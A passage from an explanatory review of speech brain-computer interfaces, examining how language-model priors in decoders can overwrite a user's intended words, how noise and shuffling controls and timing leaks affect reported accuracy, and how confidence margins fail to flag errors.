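Even a fluent error may come from the signal rather than the language model. To count overwriting, researchers would need to know both the word the user attempted and the word that best matched the signal before the language model was applied. Card and colleagues do not report such a count, so their paper does not show whether overwriting accounts for most of the errors or very few.

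The team could probably make a partial count of the errors, since it has both Harrell's final wording and recordings of his brain activity for the 23,566 sentences he corrected. Outside researchers can't make that count because the recordings and transcripts from his home use remain private.

In a study of tiredness described in the *Peer Review File*, the team compared the sounds that the neural network detected with those in the language model's final sentence, and treated a large difference as a sign of poor decoding. On the day they show in detail, the difference tended to be larger when the brain signal was weaker, which was also when Harrell appeared to be tired. So the language model seems to change more of the detected sounds when he is tired. This measure can't separate errors the model fixes from errors it introduces, but it suggests that he may depend more on the model's prior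 late in the day.

### Learning only from the successes

The neural network that reads Harrell's brain activity keeps learning, but only from copy-task sentences and from home sentences that he has confirmed as correct. This is a sensible precaution, because using unconfirmed sentences would train the network on many of its own mistakes.

The rule could still put unusual speech at a disadvantage, though this is an inference that Card and colleagues have not tested. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 sentences a man says are unusual, and his decoder gets 70% of the ordinary ones right but only 35% of the unusual ones. If he corrects nothing, he will confirm 630 ordinary sentences and 35 unusual ones. Unusual sentences would make up 10% of what he says but only about 5% of what the decoder learns from.

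In the 2024 study, the decoder was more accurate on words that appeared more often in its training data. This suggests that if the decoder usually gets a word wrong, and so gains few new examples of it, its accuracy on that word would improve slowly or fall further behind its accuracy on others.

The usual checks might not reveal the problem. During use, the system sets aside about a third of the new sentences to test each update, and it keeps the update only if the results improve. If the test sentences have passed through the same filter, they will also include too few unusual ones. An update could then pass the test even if it decodes ordinary sentences more accurately but unusual ones less accurately.

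The effect may be small, because the network learns sounds, and common words contain most of the same sounds as rare ones. Card and colleagues found in 2024 that their decoder could handle words that weren't in its training data. Harrell can also correct an unusual sentence and then confirm it, which would give the network the kind of example it lacks. When the team introduced the new network around day 600, he noticed that it got more of the hard words right. A direct test would track accuracy on rare words over time in copy tasks that include enough of them.

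### Voices without a language model

Some implants turn brain activity directly into sound, which leaves much less room for a prior. *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (Wairagkar et al., 2025) describes one built for Harrell. It has no language model or fixed vocabulary, so he could use it to say made-up words and interjections, change his intonation and sing short melodies. But listeners who transcribed its speech got a little under 60% of the words right.

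*A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication* (Littlejohn et al., 2025) describes a system that produces speech in 80-millisecond steps for a woman who lost her voice after a stroke. The network predicts each piece of output partly from the pieces before it, so it picks up some word patterns from its training sentences and has a modest built-in bias toward them.

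The gap between 60% and the 96.5% or more that Harrell's text decoder achieves can't all be due to the language model, because a system that speaks immediately must commit to each sound as it comes, while a text decoder can wait and use the whole sentence. The comparison still suggests that, for now, a user who gives up the language model loses a lot of intelligibility.

Even if the device has no language model, listeners still use their own expectations to interpret unclear speech. They may take an unclear "goat" for "guest", but they can at least hear that the word was unclear and ask.

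The trade-off may be getting easier. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes new work by the UC Davis team in which the delay was only 10 milliseconds. A reanalysis raised the intelligibility of the words to 94%. Outside experts said the team still needed to test the improvement in real time. If it holds up in live conversation, there would be much less need for a strong prior.

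The same report describes a newer participant, T21, a 58-year-old woman who trained as a singer and lost her voice to ALS. With her implant, she was able to sing a musical scale. Pitch also matters in speech, where it can make "you're coming" a question or an order. If a system produced only text, the listener or a speech synthesiser would have to guess which one the speaker meant.

When an implant speaks immediately, users have no time to check the words first, so they would have to notice a mistake as they heard it and correct themselves, as other speakers do.

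### Output when there is no message

A decoder can also produce words when the user isn't trying to say anything. Harrell sometimes fell asleep with the device on, and it occasionally decoded his brain activity as speech and printed nonsense. The *Peer Review File* reports 3,714 "sentences" from times when he appeared tired or asleep, compared with 139,364 from when he was alert.

The team counted him as tired or asleep if the eye tracker had found no gaze for at least two minutes. Some of the 3,714 may therefore be real attempts to speak, made when he was tired and had looked away. The false ones did little harm because the device reads text aloud only if he chooses. He can also now switch speech detection off. A device that produced a voice directly could play false output aloud without his approval.

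Other people's speech may also trigger an implant. In *Don't Put Words in My Mouth*, Schippers and colleagues (2025) used recordings from the surface of the brain to train a decoder to tell speaking from rest, and found that it also responded when people were only listening. An implant that switched on whenever a visitor talked would be a serious nuisance to its user. Developers can reduce the risk by including examples of listening in the training data.

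A harder problem is that an implant might pick up private thoughts. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* found that some imagined speech produces signals similar to those of attempted speech, but weaker. When participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the researchers could detect traces of the numbers, though nobody had asked the participants to say them.

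The researchers tested two safeguards. For implants that decode attempted speech, they trained the network to treat imagined speech as silence. For implants designed to decode imagined speech, they added an unlocking phrase, "chitty chitty bang bang", which the user has to imagine before decoding starts. The system recognised the phrase more than 98% of the time. People rarely think such an unusual phrase by accident, but after unlocking the device the user would still need a way to keep stray thoughts out of a conversation.

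## How much of the output comes from the person and how much from the language model?

A member of the team behind Harrell's implant wrote in Discover Magazine that its output is "a highly educated guess" that balances the decoded speech sounds against two language models. To find out how much of the output depends on the person, researchers replace the person's signal with one that carries no message and rerun the otherwise unchanged system. Any accuracy that remains can't have come from the person.

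The decoder that always printed "nurse" would fail this test, because it would still be right in 200 of 210 attempts with noise in place of the woman's brain signal. Metzger and colleagues' spelling system passed, because its results collapsed when they fed it random letter probabilities.

Doubts about how much of the output comes from the person are greatest for recordings made outside the skull, where the signal is so weak that most of the output might come from a good language model. Researchers in that field often record people who are listening or reading, because they then know the correct words and when each one began.

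### Ways to take the signal away

The simplest version of the test runs the language model by itself. Its score measures how many words the system could get right from the situation alone, for instance from knowing that the speaker is a patient and the sentence has five words. If the full decoder does no better, the brain recording added nothing.

Feeding noise through the whole decoder can also expose leaks, because a decoder may rely on some property of its input unrelated to the brain, such as its length. If noise scores well, there must be a leak somewhere. A bad score is weaker evidence that there is no leak, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, noise may score badly just because it is unlike anything in the decoder's training data.

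Shuffling avoids this problem by giving the decoder a real recording from a different sentence. If accuracy drops, the decoder needs the right recording, but it may be using the recording's length rather than the brain activity in it. Longer sentences have longer recordings, so shuffling can change both.

In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues tested a decoder that recovered the gist of stories people heard in an MRI scanner by disrupting one part of it at a time. When they replaced the scores based on brain activity with random ones, the decoder's accuracy fell to chance, although its language model could still write fluent English. When they reset the linguistic context instead, accuracy dropped for a while and then recovered, which could not have happened if the language model were merely continuing its own story. Yang and colleagues take the random-score result as evidence that brain activity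 kept constraining the text, even with a strong prior.

### When noise scored as well as brain activity

In 2022 Wang and Ji presented a system that produced sentences from the scalp recordings (EEG) of people reading. It scored 40 out of 100 on BLEU-1, which roughly measures how many of the output words also occur in the correct sentence. But before each guess, the system received the correct words up to that point, a procedure called teacher forcing. Given "he won the Nobel", a language model can produce "Prize" without any brain data.

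Hyejeong Jo and colleagues later ran several systems of this type on noise. According to Yang and colleagues, the scores were comparable to those on real recordings, with and without teacher forcing. They add that the result applies to the reading systems tested and does not prove that EEG decoding is impossible.

In a later comparison without teacher forcing, the 2022 system scored only 11.9 on word overlap. The comparison also measured how often a generated sentence could be matched to its target among 23 distractors. The 2022 system's rate was 4.17%, the same as chance, so its sentences gave no detectable clue to what the person had read. Its word overlap presumably came from words like "the" and "was". A newer system, SemKey, scored lower on word overlap, at 9.0, but its sentences were matched correctly 16% of the time.

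Scores that reward similar meaning can mislead too. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked what would happen if a decoder answered "the the" to every sentence. About 95% of the words would be wrong, but the answer scored 0.868 on BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning. That is higher than the roughly 0.84 reported for decoding real brain recordings.

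A more recent EEG system, *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026), first extracts a few keywords from the recording, then has a language model build a sentence around them with help from a collection of sentences prepared for the task. Its developers compared the decoded keywords with random ones and concluded that the gains do not come from the language model alone. But the same keywords can fit sentences with very different meanings. One set was "win", "medal", "later", "serve" and "president", which could describe an athlete who won a medal and later served as president of her club, or a president who later served drinks to the medal winners. The language model might well write the first sentence even if the person had read the second.

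### Recognising a sentence by its length

Zhang and colleagues found a leak in another kind of test, in which a model had to predict the next word of a story from brain recordings of people listening to it. The recordings were made with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head. The model's first choice was right 90.6% of the time with real recordings of varying length and 66.3% of the time with random noise of the same lengths, compared with 0.8% for random guessing.

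Computers fill out short inputs with blank padding, so the model could infer how long each sentence lasted from where the padding started. If only one sentence lasts 4.3 seconds, a model that has learned this can predict its words without any brain activity.

When Zhang and colleagues made all the inputs the same length, the score fell to 1.53% on noise and 5.10% on real recordings. They describe the noise result as near chance, although it is about 30 times the 0.05% expected from guessing. Real recordings scored 24 percentage points higher than noise when the lengths varied but less than four points higher when they didn't, so subtracting the noise score would not have corrected the original result.

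*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) reports a subtler leak in an influential decoder that d'Ascoli and colleagues published in 2025. The decoder cuts an MEG recording into three-second windows, one starting at each word the person hears, and processes all the windows in a sentence together. Most words are much shorter than three seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap. By matching the shared part, the network can calculate how much later the second word began. This gives it roughly how long the first word lasted, which alone helps to distinguish "the" from "because".

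Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the brain recording with a synthetic signal and cut it into windows at the same moments. On the 50 most common words, the decoder got 22.0% right with the synthetic signal and 22.3% with the real recording. When they supplied only the intervals between words, it got 22.9%. A decoder that processed each window of the real recording separately, and so couldn't measure how much the windows overlapped, got 9.5%.

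Not every decoder with aligned windows has the same leak. Brain2Qwerty, which decodes the brain activity of people typing, identified 34.9% of characters from real recordings but only 6.8% from synthetic signals, not far above the chance level of 3.45%. Its successor doesn't need to know when each key was pressed.

These results cast doubt on whether some decoders were reading brain activity, but they are not evidence of overwriting. A prior overwrites a message when the signal supports one message and the decoder prints another. Noise supports no message, and the shortcuts mostly led to correct words. Using word duration is also sometimes legitimate. In the listening experiments, the timing came from the audio file, but a woman who attempts to speak sets the length of each word herself, so the timing is part of her signal.

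### Context that comes from the person

After removing the length cue, Zhang and colleagues had the decoder pick which audio clip a person was hearing. It chose the right one of 1,464 clips 44.4% of the time on one set of recordings, and the right one of 825 clips 21.7% of the time on another. On the first set, 95.7% of its mistakes were clips from the wrong sentence.

They then let the decoder use the rest of the sentence. If several recordings in a row each somewhat supported clips from the same sentence, the decoder raised the scores of all that sentence's clips. Accuracy rose to 52.1% on the first set and 28.6% on the second. The decoder used no language model, so this context came from the person's own brain activity and the sentence boundaries that the researchers supplied.

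To check this, they mixed each recording with one made while the person was hearing something else. In this check, context added 8.6 percentage points with clean recordings, 2.7 with half of the original signal left, and nothing with a tenth or less. This kind of context makes the evidence in a recording more useful but can't replace it.

The standard version of the method corrects for sentence length, because longer sentences contain more clips and so collect more support. Without that correction, accuracy jumped to 71.2%, partly because the decoder favoured long sentences. A team that looked only at accuracy would have chosen the flawed version.

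### Two weak sources and one better sentence

Jayalath and Parker Jones also measured what a language model adds. They built 100 short sentences that a hospital patient might say, such as "Can you open the window?", by stringing together MEG recordings of single words. All the recordings came from one person who had listened to many hours of audiobooks, podcasts and spoken sentences. The decoder chose from 92 words and knew how many words each sentence contained. It had five recordings for every word, each from a different time the person heard it.

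| What the decoder used | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Brain recordings alone | 74.3% |
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| Brain recordings and language model | 36.6% |
| Shuffled brain recordings and language model | 88.3% |
| Noise and language model | 97.1% |

The brain recordings and the language model each got only about a quarter of the words right alone, but together they got nearly two thirds. The combination worked well because the recordings helped with verbs, while the language model contributed most to small grammatical words. Since some of the accuracy depends on having both, nobody can say what percentage of the finished sentence came from the brain. Adding the recordings to the language model removes 37 points of error, and adding the language model to the recordings removes 38, but these are largely the same improvement counted twice.

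How much the recordings appear to contribute depends heavily on the choice of control. Noise with the language model did worse than the language model alone, because the decoder treated the noise as evidence. Someone who compared the full system only with the noise condition would credit the recordings with 60 points instead of 37.

Five recordings per word is also more than the system would get in ordinary use, since people normally say a word once. With one recording per word, the full system's error rate was 65.6%, only eight percentage points lower than that of the language model alone.

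### How the weight and the prompt change the answer

The experiment comes closer to measuring overwriting when the fusion weight changes and the brain recordings stay the same:

| Weight on the language model | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74.3% |
| 0.25 | 40.8% |
| 0.5 | 36.6% |
| 1 | 47.7% |
| 2 | 59.7% |

The error rate rose by 23 points when the weight on the prior increased from 0.5 to 2. The decoder must have got more words wrong that it had got right at 0.5 than it newly corrected. Jayalath and Parker Jones do not list these words, but they found that accuracy depended more on how predictable a word was in its sentence than on its sound, its length or how often it occurred in the training data. They found this at the best weight, so even a well-tuned decoder did better on predictable words.

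The language model also received a short instruction, or prompt, describing the situation: "A patient communicates a short request to hospital staff." The error rate was 36.6% with this prompt and 55.2% with one that said only "Sentence:". The researchers' one-line description therefore lowered the error rate by almost 19 percentage points without any new information from the brain.

On a second set of 100 sentences, with a wider range of questions and statements, the hospital prompt helped only half as much, lowering the error rate from 53.9% to 44.8%. Both sets consisted of things that patients might say to staff or visitors. The study didn't test a patient who wants to argue about a film, where the hospital prompt could easily do harm. The researchers drafted the sentences with the help of GPT-6 Astra, a language model, and then reviewed them. Sentences that one language model helped to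 write are probably easier than average for another to predict, which would make the prior look more helpful than it is.

### How much signal does a sentence need?

Shalev (2026), in *Simulated transcranial ultrasound of human language cortex*, builds the language model's contribution into the score. The study uses the decoder by Tang and colleagues, again on people listening to stories. For each 20-second passage, the decoder's language model writes 4,000 texts without seeing any brain data. Shalev counts how many of these are at least as close to the true words as the decoded text is, and converts the count into bits:

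evidence = log₂(4,001 / (1 + count)) − the average for a text written without the brain

Each extra bit means that half as many of the brain-free texts match or beat the decoded text. If 124 of the 4,000 do, the first term is 5 bits. When chance alone decides the ranking, this term averages about 1.4 bits, and subtracting that average leaves about 3.6 bits as evidence from the brain. Texts generated without the recording average zero after this subtraction, however fluent they are.

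With clean recordings and 15 hours of training data, the decoder typically reached about 5 bits. But when Shalev added noise, the decoder fell below that level once the signal-to-noise ratio had dropped by between 17% and 41%, depending on the person.

Shalev also tested programs that only checked whether a given text matched the recording. They worked with far more noise than the decoder and reached their target with 11 or 12 minutes of training data, while the decoder needed 3.2 to 6.6 hours. Their target was lower, at one bit, but their advantage under noise didn't depend on where Shalev set the targets. This suggests that a recording too poor to produce a sentence from could still help to reject a wrong one. But so far, the wrong texts have come from other stories or other parts of the same story. Telling "I can swallow this" from "I can't swallow this" is much harder, and Shalev did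 not test paraphrases or negations.

### Imagined speech needs a heavier prior

In *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues, 2026), 13 trained musicians either listened to two short poems or imagined them. The researchers trained a decoder on the listening sessions and used a second program to convert each recording of imagined speech into an estimate of the matching listening recording. Without a language model at the decoding stage, the decoder got 14.2% of the words right for listening and 7.1% for imagining. A decoder trained on shuffled pairs got about 4% in both cases, so the recordings of imagined speech carried some information about the words, but not much.

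One of the researchers' controls used a blank recording. An early version of the decoder, trained only to match the language in the poems, scored above chance on it because it had learned to fall back on frequent words. The part of the system that was supposed to read the brain therefore had a small prior toward those words. When the researchers also trained the decoder to match the sound of the poems, its accuracy on blank input dropped to chance.

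They then added a language model and varied its share of the final score from 0 to 1. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate share for both listening and imagining, but for imagined speech the best share was higher and the language model improved the results by a larger proportion. When the decoder ranked its ten candidate words using only one source, the brain recording worked better than the language model for listening but worse for imagining. At many settings, combining the imagined-speech recordings with the language model did no better than using the language model alone.

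These results come from a search that used the decoder's own earlier guesses as context. When the researchers supplied the true preceding words instead, the best share was close to 1 in both conditions, and the brain recording added little. Because the text came from two known poems, the correct beginning of a line nearly determined what came next. As in Zhang and Liu's experiment, perfect context made a strong prior look safer than it is.

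Part of the difference between listening and imagining comes from the arithmetic. Under Bayes' rule, a weak brain signal gives many words similar probabilities, so it has less influence even if its weight stays the same. But Maghsoudi and colleagues first rescaled the brain scores and the language-model scores to the same spread. This makes the small differences in a weak signal as large as those in a clear one, so the language model needs more weight to compensate.

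Jayalath and Parker Jones saw the same pattern with heard speech. The language model weight that worked best fell from 1.5 with one recording per word to 1 with two and 0.5 with three or more.

Maghsoudi and colleagues suggest that future implants could rely more on context when the user's signal is uncertain. This should reduce total errors, but unusual messages would be the first to be overwritten when the signal is weak. Their experiment can't show how many would be lost, because its whole vocabulary came from the two poems and nobody said anything unexpected.

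### Attempted speech

Implants that decode attempted speech leave less doubt that the brain recording matters. Card and colleagues report more than 99% word accuracy in copy tasks with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and no language model could predict the prompts that accurately without the brain signal.

*Brain2Speech-Net* (Chandra, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of producing a voice from the brain recordings of the woman in Willett and colleagues' study. One used language models to help decode her attempted speech into text and then read the text aloud, with a word error rate of 20.6%. The other went from speech sounds to a voice without producing text, with an error rate of 47.2%. Chandra and colleagues warn that strong language models "may also override neural evidence", but they do not count how often this happens. The 27-point gap does not measure the language models' share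 of the output, because the two systems differ in other ways.

A system may also get good results by remembering sentences from its training data. Chandra and colleagues found that the system without text decoding had an error rate of only 6.8% on its training sentences. Its error rate on new sentences was about seven times as high, so testing it only on training sentences would have made it look far more accurate than it was.

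Counting errors can also involve a prior. Chandra and colleagues transcribed the synthetic voices with Whisper, a speech recogniser that made errors on 2.5% of words even in their clean reference speech. A recogniser favours likely wording, so it may turn an unclear word into a plausible one and make the voice seem clearer than it is. It can also introduce mistakes. Zhang and colleagues note that automatic transcripts can drop negations or collapse clauses into repetitive loops. If the reference text is missing a "not" for this reason, a decoder that correctly preserves the word will be marked wrong.

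Removing the signal is also a coarse test for a good implant, because it gives an average over all sentences. An implant could pass easily while still changing every "purse" to "nurse". To detect that, researchers would have to run the comparison separately on sentences to which the language model assigns low probability, and record which words the model corrected and which it made wrong.

### Does a decoded word show that someone meant to say it?

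Even if a decoder passes every control and clearly depends on brain activity, that activity may have nothing to do with what the person wants to say.

In the listening experiments, the words were an audiobook narrator's. A good result shows that the brain carries traces of words a person has heard. The same decoder might pick up words from a radio in the next room, much as listening triggered the speech detector of Schippers and colleagues. One of the hospital sentences of Jayalath and Parker Jones, "Can you open the window?", reads like a request, but the person whose brain they recorded never asked for anything and never heard that sentence.

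Imagined speech is closer to intention because the person forms the words deliberately, but in most experiments a researcher chooses the words. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, participants silently told five one-minute stories, and the researchers compared the decoded text with recordings of the same people telling the stories aloud. The decoder recovered some of the gist of the imagined stories, but the experiment did not show that it could transmit a new message. People can also rehearse a story, or an angry reply, without wanting anyone to hear it.

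Imagined speech is also hard to decode reliably from the scalp. Yang and colleagues describe an audit that rebuilt published EEG methods and ran them on several datasets. On average, the results were statistically significant for only 36.1% of the participants in a dataset, and accuracy was lower than in the original reports.

Attempted speech gives the best evidence of intention because the person is trying to say particular words, and in free use they have also chosen those words. But free use has no prompt to compare the output with, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the language model changed the words.

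## Can the system tell when its guess is wrong?

An outsider may not be able to tell whether a language model changed someone's words, but the decoder has a score for every candidate, which the outsider lacks. Its software can check how far the top candidate scored above the next one. If the gap is small, the decoder can mark the sentence as doubtful, show several options or print nothing. This is called selective output, and it only works if the decoder's confidence tends to be lower when its guess is wrong.

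Suppose the woman whose decoder always prints "nurse" sets it to print a word only when its probability is at least 90%. When her signal favours "nurse", the prior also favours it, and its probability is 98%. When her signal favours "purse", the probability of "nurse" drops to 87%, so the decoder shows her both words and she picks one. On average, she has to choose in 57.5 of her 210 attempts. In the other 152.5, the decoder prints "nurse" and is wrong only 2.5 times. She can now write "purse" in three quarters of the attempts where she means it, and the decoder still uses the prior.

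This makes extra work for her, especially when she means the unusual word. She has to confirm the word three quarters of the time when she means "purse", compared with a quarter of the time when she means "nurse".

A heavier prior would remove the warning. With a fusion weight of 2, the output is the same as it was at a weight of 1, but the probability of "nurse" is over 99% even when her signal favours "purse", so the decoder never gives her a choice.

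Kim, Ko and Lee (2025), in *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG*, tested a system that decodes speech from scalp recordings and can withhold uncertain guesses. Healthy adults said one of twelve words or phrases aloud, such as "pain", "toilet" and "help me", or rested. The researchers trained 32 small networks, averaged the probabilities they gave each option, and withheld the answer when the average was spread over many options. The system was right 70.9% of the time when it always answered, and 87% when it answered only the half of cases where it was most certain.

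The system also answered at a similar rate for each word, between 45% and 56% of the time. But all the words were equally common in the experiment and there was no language model, so no word started out less likely than the others.

### Counting repairs and regressions

Zhang and Liu studied how a prior affects confidence, using existing brain recordings of people listening to speech. They kept the brain signal's scores separate from the prior's, so they could check each answer before and after applying the prior. They could then count repairs, regressions and residual errors, which are answers that were wrong both times.

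One of their priors involved no language model. It used earlier recordings in the same sentence to raise the scores of clips from the likeliest sentences. The others used a language model that received either the true preceding words or the decoder's own guesses. These are the results for 71,736 recordings, averaged over three decoders:

| Source of the prior | Weight | Repairs | Regressions | Change in accuracy (points) |
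|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier brain recordings | 2.7 | 10,381 | 51 | +14.4 |
| Language model, true words | 0.5 | 10,575 | 2,542 | +11.2 |
| Language model, true words | 1 | 12,434 | 5,865 | +9.2 |
| Language model, own guesses | 0.15 | 2,121 | 1,223 | +1.3 |
| Language model, own guesses | 0.5 | 4,059 | 4,554 | −0.7 |

The regressions are close to a direct count of overwriting, which the published results on Harrell's implant don't include. In the last row, the prior corrected about 4,000 answers and spoiled about 4,500, or one in seven of the answers that the signal alone had got right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy changed by less than one point, and a developer who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the prior did very little.

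The first two rows have almost the same number of repairs, but the language model caused about fifty times as many regressions. One likely reason is that the first prior came from the listener's own brain activity, so it was less likely to favour common wording.

### When a bigger lead means a likelier error

Zhang and Liu measured confidence by the margin, the gap between the two highest scores after the prior is applied. The scores are logarithms, so a margin of 3 means the decoder gives its first choice about 20 times the probability of its second.

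They judged the margin by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher margin than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect measure scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. With the prior based on earlier recordings, the margin scored 0.87, which looks good enough to rely on.

But many of those right answers were easy, because the signal had already picked the correct clip. Zhang and Liu therefore took only the answers that were wrong before the prior acted, and tested whether the margin could separate repairs from residual errors. The result depended on where the correct clip had started in the signal's ranking:

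| Starting rank of the correct clip | AUROC | Repaired, smallest quarter of margins | Repaired, largest quarter of margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.70 | 42.4% | 84.4% |
| 4–5 | 0.58 | 30.8% | 48.2% |
| 6–10 | 0.49 | 20.6% | 19.2% |
| 11–20 | 0.42 | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| 21–50 | 0.39 | 1.4% | 0.6% |

Near the top of the ranking, answers with large margins were more likely to be repairs than answers with small ones, but further down they were less likely to be. Cases in which the correct clip started below rank 20 made up 46.6% of the remaining errors.

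Repairs from so far down were rare, with only 58 per decoder at ranks 21 to 50, so almost every answer in that group was wrong whatever its margin. Many of these wrong answers had large margins and would not look doubtful. The table also can't be used to flag them while a decoder is in use, because working out the starting rank requires knowing the correct answer. Zhang and Liu found a similar pattern in recordings of 96 Dutch listeners, where the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.41, though the last group had too few repairs to rule out chance.

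In one recording, the correct clip initially ranked 40th. The top two clips were both wrong and almost level, with a margin of 0.07. The prior moved the correct clip up to 7th, but the top two were still both wrong, and the margin between them rose to 3.54, or odds of about 34 to 1.

In another recording, the prior moved the correct clip from 22nd to first, but with a margin of only 0.61. In a case where the prior made the result worse, it moved the correct clip from first to second, behind a wrong clip with a margin of 2.41. If the decoder had released only answers with a margin above 1, it would have released both errors and withheld the corrected answer.

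### Why repairs win narrowly

A repair has to come from behind. Let G be the gap on the signal scores between the correct candidate and the leader. Let B be the biggest advantage that the prior, after weighting, can give one candidate over another. The correct candidate uses up G just to draw level, so it can finish ahead of the old leader by at most B − G. The margin is its lead over whichever candidate comes second. That candidate scores at least as high as the old leader, so:

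margin of a repair ≤ B − G

If B is 4, a candidate that starts 1 point behind can win by up to 3 points. One that starts 3.5 points behind can win by at most half a point, and one that starts 5 points behind can't win at all.

An error doesn't have to close any gap. Suppose a funeral director tries to say "hearse" in a conversation about a patient who died in hospital:

| Candidate | Signal | Prior | Total |
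|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | 5.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| "purse" | 4.9 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| "hearse" | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

On the signal alone, "nurse" beats "purse" by 0.1 points, so the decoder's low confidence is justified. The prior raises that margin to 4.1. It also moves "hearse" from 4.9 points behind "purse" to 2.9 behind. But the margin only compares "nurse" with "purse", so it contains no information about the word he meant.

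The lower the correct clip started, the more often the margin compared two wrong answers. Among residual errors, the correct clip finished second 75% of the time when it started at rank 2 or 3, but only 2% of the time when it started at ranks 21 to 50.

The limit on repairs explains the reversal better with the prior based on earlier recordings than with a language model. With the earlier recordings, the limit alone was enough to prove that the order must be reversed in 16 of the 21 combinations of weight and rank where Zhang and Liu observed a reversal. With a language model that had the true preceding words, it was enough in only 1 of the 29 combinations where they observed one. A language model's scores range so widely that B becomes very large, so the limit hardly restricts anything and explains only part of the reversal.

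Raising the fusion weight raises B, which allows repairs to have larger margins. As the weight on the first prior rose from 0.5 to 4, repairs began to have larger margins than errors at progressively lower starting ranks, down to 20th. But the best weight for confidence may not be the best for accuracy. With a language model and the true words, repairs had larger margins than errors in every group at a weight of 1, although the gain in accuracy had peaked at a lower weight.

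When the language model had only the decoder's own guesses, accuracy was highest at a weight of 0.15, where the margin ranked errors above repairs in every group with enough repairs to measure. Real decoders also have to rely on their own earlier output, so this result is more worrying than the headline figure of 0.39.

### Why rescaling the score doesn't help

Engineers often fix an over-confident system by recalibrating it. They check how often its answers are right at each level of confidence and relabel the levels to match, so that answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time.

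This would help the woman whose fusion weight is 2. Her decoder gives "nurse" a probability of 99.3% when the signal favours "purse" and 99.9% when it favours "nurse". Both probabilities are too high, but the doubtful cases still get the lower one, so relabelling the probabilities would restore the warning.

Recalibration can't fix a wrong order, because it always gives a bigger margin a higher confidence. If the error with a margin of 3.54 gets a new confidence of 60%, the repair with a margin of 0.61 must get less than 60%. Every pair stays in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same.

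The decoder loses the information when it adds the scores together. A total of 9 could come from a strong signal with no help from the prior, or from a weak signal with a lot of help. Zhang and Liu therefore looked at the prior's own margin, the gap between its top two sentences before fusion. At ranks 21 to 50, this margin had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.39 for the final margin. The prior's top sentence was right 98% of the time in the fifth of cases with the widest margins, and 20% of the time in the fifth with the narrowest.

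They then trained small networks to estimate confidence from both sets of scores. The decoder could output a short list of clips or withhold its answer. They compared versions at the setting where about 92% of the lists contained the correct clip. The decoder produced a list for 56.7% of recordings when it used only the final margin, and for 74.5% when it used all the separate scores.

The lists contained five or six clips on average, so the user would still have to choose. When the decoder had to give a single answer, it answered 58.3% of the time, up from 48.7%, and about nine in ten answers were right in both cases. The prior's scores also accounted for only a small part of the improvement. More detailed measures of the final scores raised the share of lists from 56.7% to 66.6%, the signal's own scores raised it to 72.5%, and the prior's scores added the last two points.

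The improved decoder still made some confident errors. When the correct clip had initially ranked below 50th, the decoder produced a list for 31% of recordings, and only 7% of those lists contained the correct clip. The prior's margin was also a much weaker guide when the prior came from a language model. The margin's AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.76 when the model was given the true preceding words, and from 0.53 to 0.70 when it was given the decoder's own guesses.

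These results came from an offline analysis of heard speech in which the correct clip was always among the candidates. A speech implant has to search an enormous number of possible sentences and may drop the right one early. If it does, keeping the scores separate could still help the implant withhold a bad sentence, but nobody could choose the right one from its list.

### Letting doubt set the strength of the prior

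A decoder could also use its uncertainty earlier, to set how much the prior influences the answer. Bayes' rule already does this to some extent, but only if the neural network's probabilities reflect how clear the signal is.

Speech implants often can't detect their own wrong guesses. Huang, Narasimha and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Co-Control in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, found that networks trained in the usual way are over-confident, even when they are wrong. The cause is the training method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC). Researchers know which sentence a participant attempted but not when each sound began, so the network has to work out the timing, which it does by making very confident predictions.

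*The Hidden Limitations of CTC in SOTA Brain-to-Text BCI Systems* (2025) reports that the network detects each speech sound in a single time step of 40 or 80 milliseconds and outputs "blank" around it, though the sound typically lasts longer. According to the abstract, words with a probability below 10% in their sentence have three times the error rate of frequent words.

To test whether confidence matters in its own right, Huang and colleagues changed the network's probabilities but kept its best guesses the same. More accurate probabilities produced more varied candidate sentences, and the language model was better at picking the one the user intended. The researchers also developed a training method that works out the timing first and then learns to identify the sounds. It gave more reliable probabilities without making the decoder less accurate.

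This could reduce overwriting, though Huang and colleagues did not count how often overwriting happened. If a network is 99% sure of "purse" when the woman said "nurse", only a strong prior can correct it, and that same prior will also change many correct readings of "purse". A weaker prior is enough to correct errors if the network is 99% sure only when the signal is clear.

A language model can also do more harm than good. In a P300 speller, letters flash on a screen, and the user's brain responds about 300 to 500 milliseconds after the letter they want flashes. *When More Is Not Better* (2026) compared several additions to such a speller. Calibrating it for the individual user helped most. Adding a language model lowered accuracy on average, required more repetitions and reduced how fast the user could convey information.

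One remedy is to use the language model only when it's likely to help, but that may be hard to judge. Zhang and Liu cite work by Gorenshtein and colleagues (2026) on the limits of adjusting the balance from trial to trial in P300 spellers.

Another option is to wait for more evidence. Memmott, Gaines and colleagues simulated a speller that chose a letter once its probability reached 80%, in *Simulated online typing performance in a cBCI using different language models*. Without a language model, the speller was about as accurate, but the evidence built up more slowly. So if a speller can keep flashing letters until one reaches the threshold, the language model's main benefit may be speed.

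The 80% threshold still needs a rule requiring some minimum evidence from the brain, though. Prior odds of 20 to 1 are a probability of 95%, so without that rule the speller could choose an expected letter before any letter had flashed, without any input from the user.

### Detecting the user's reaction

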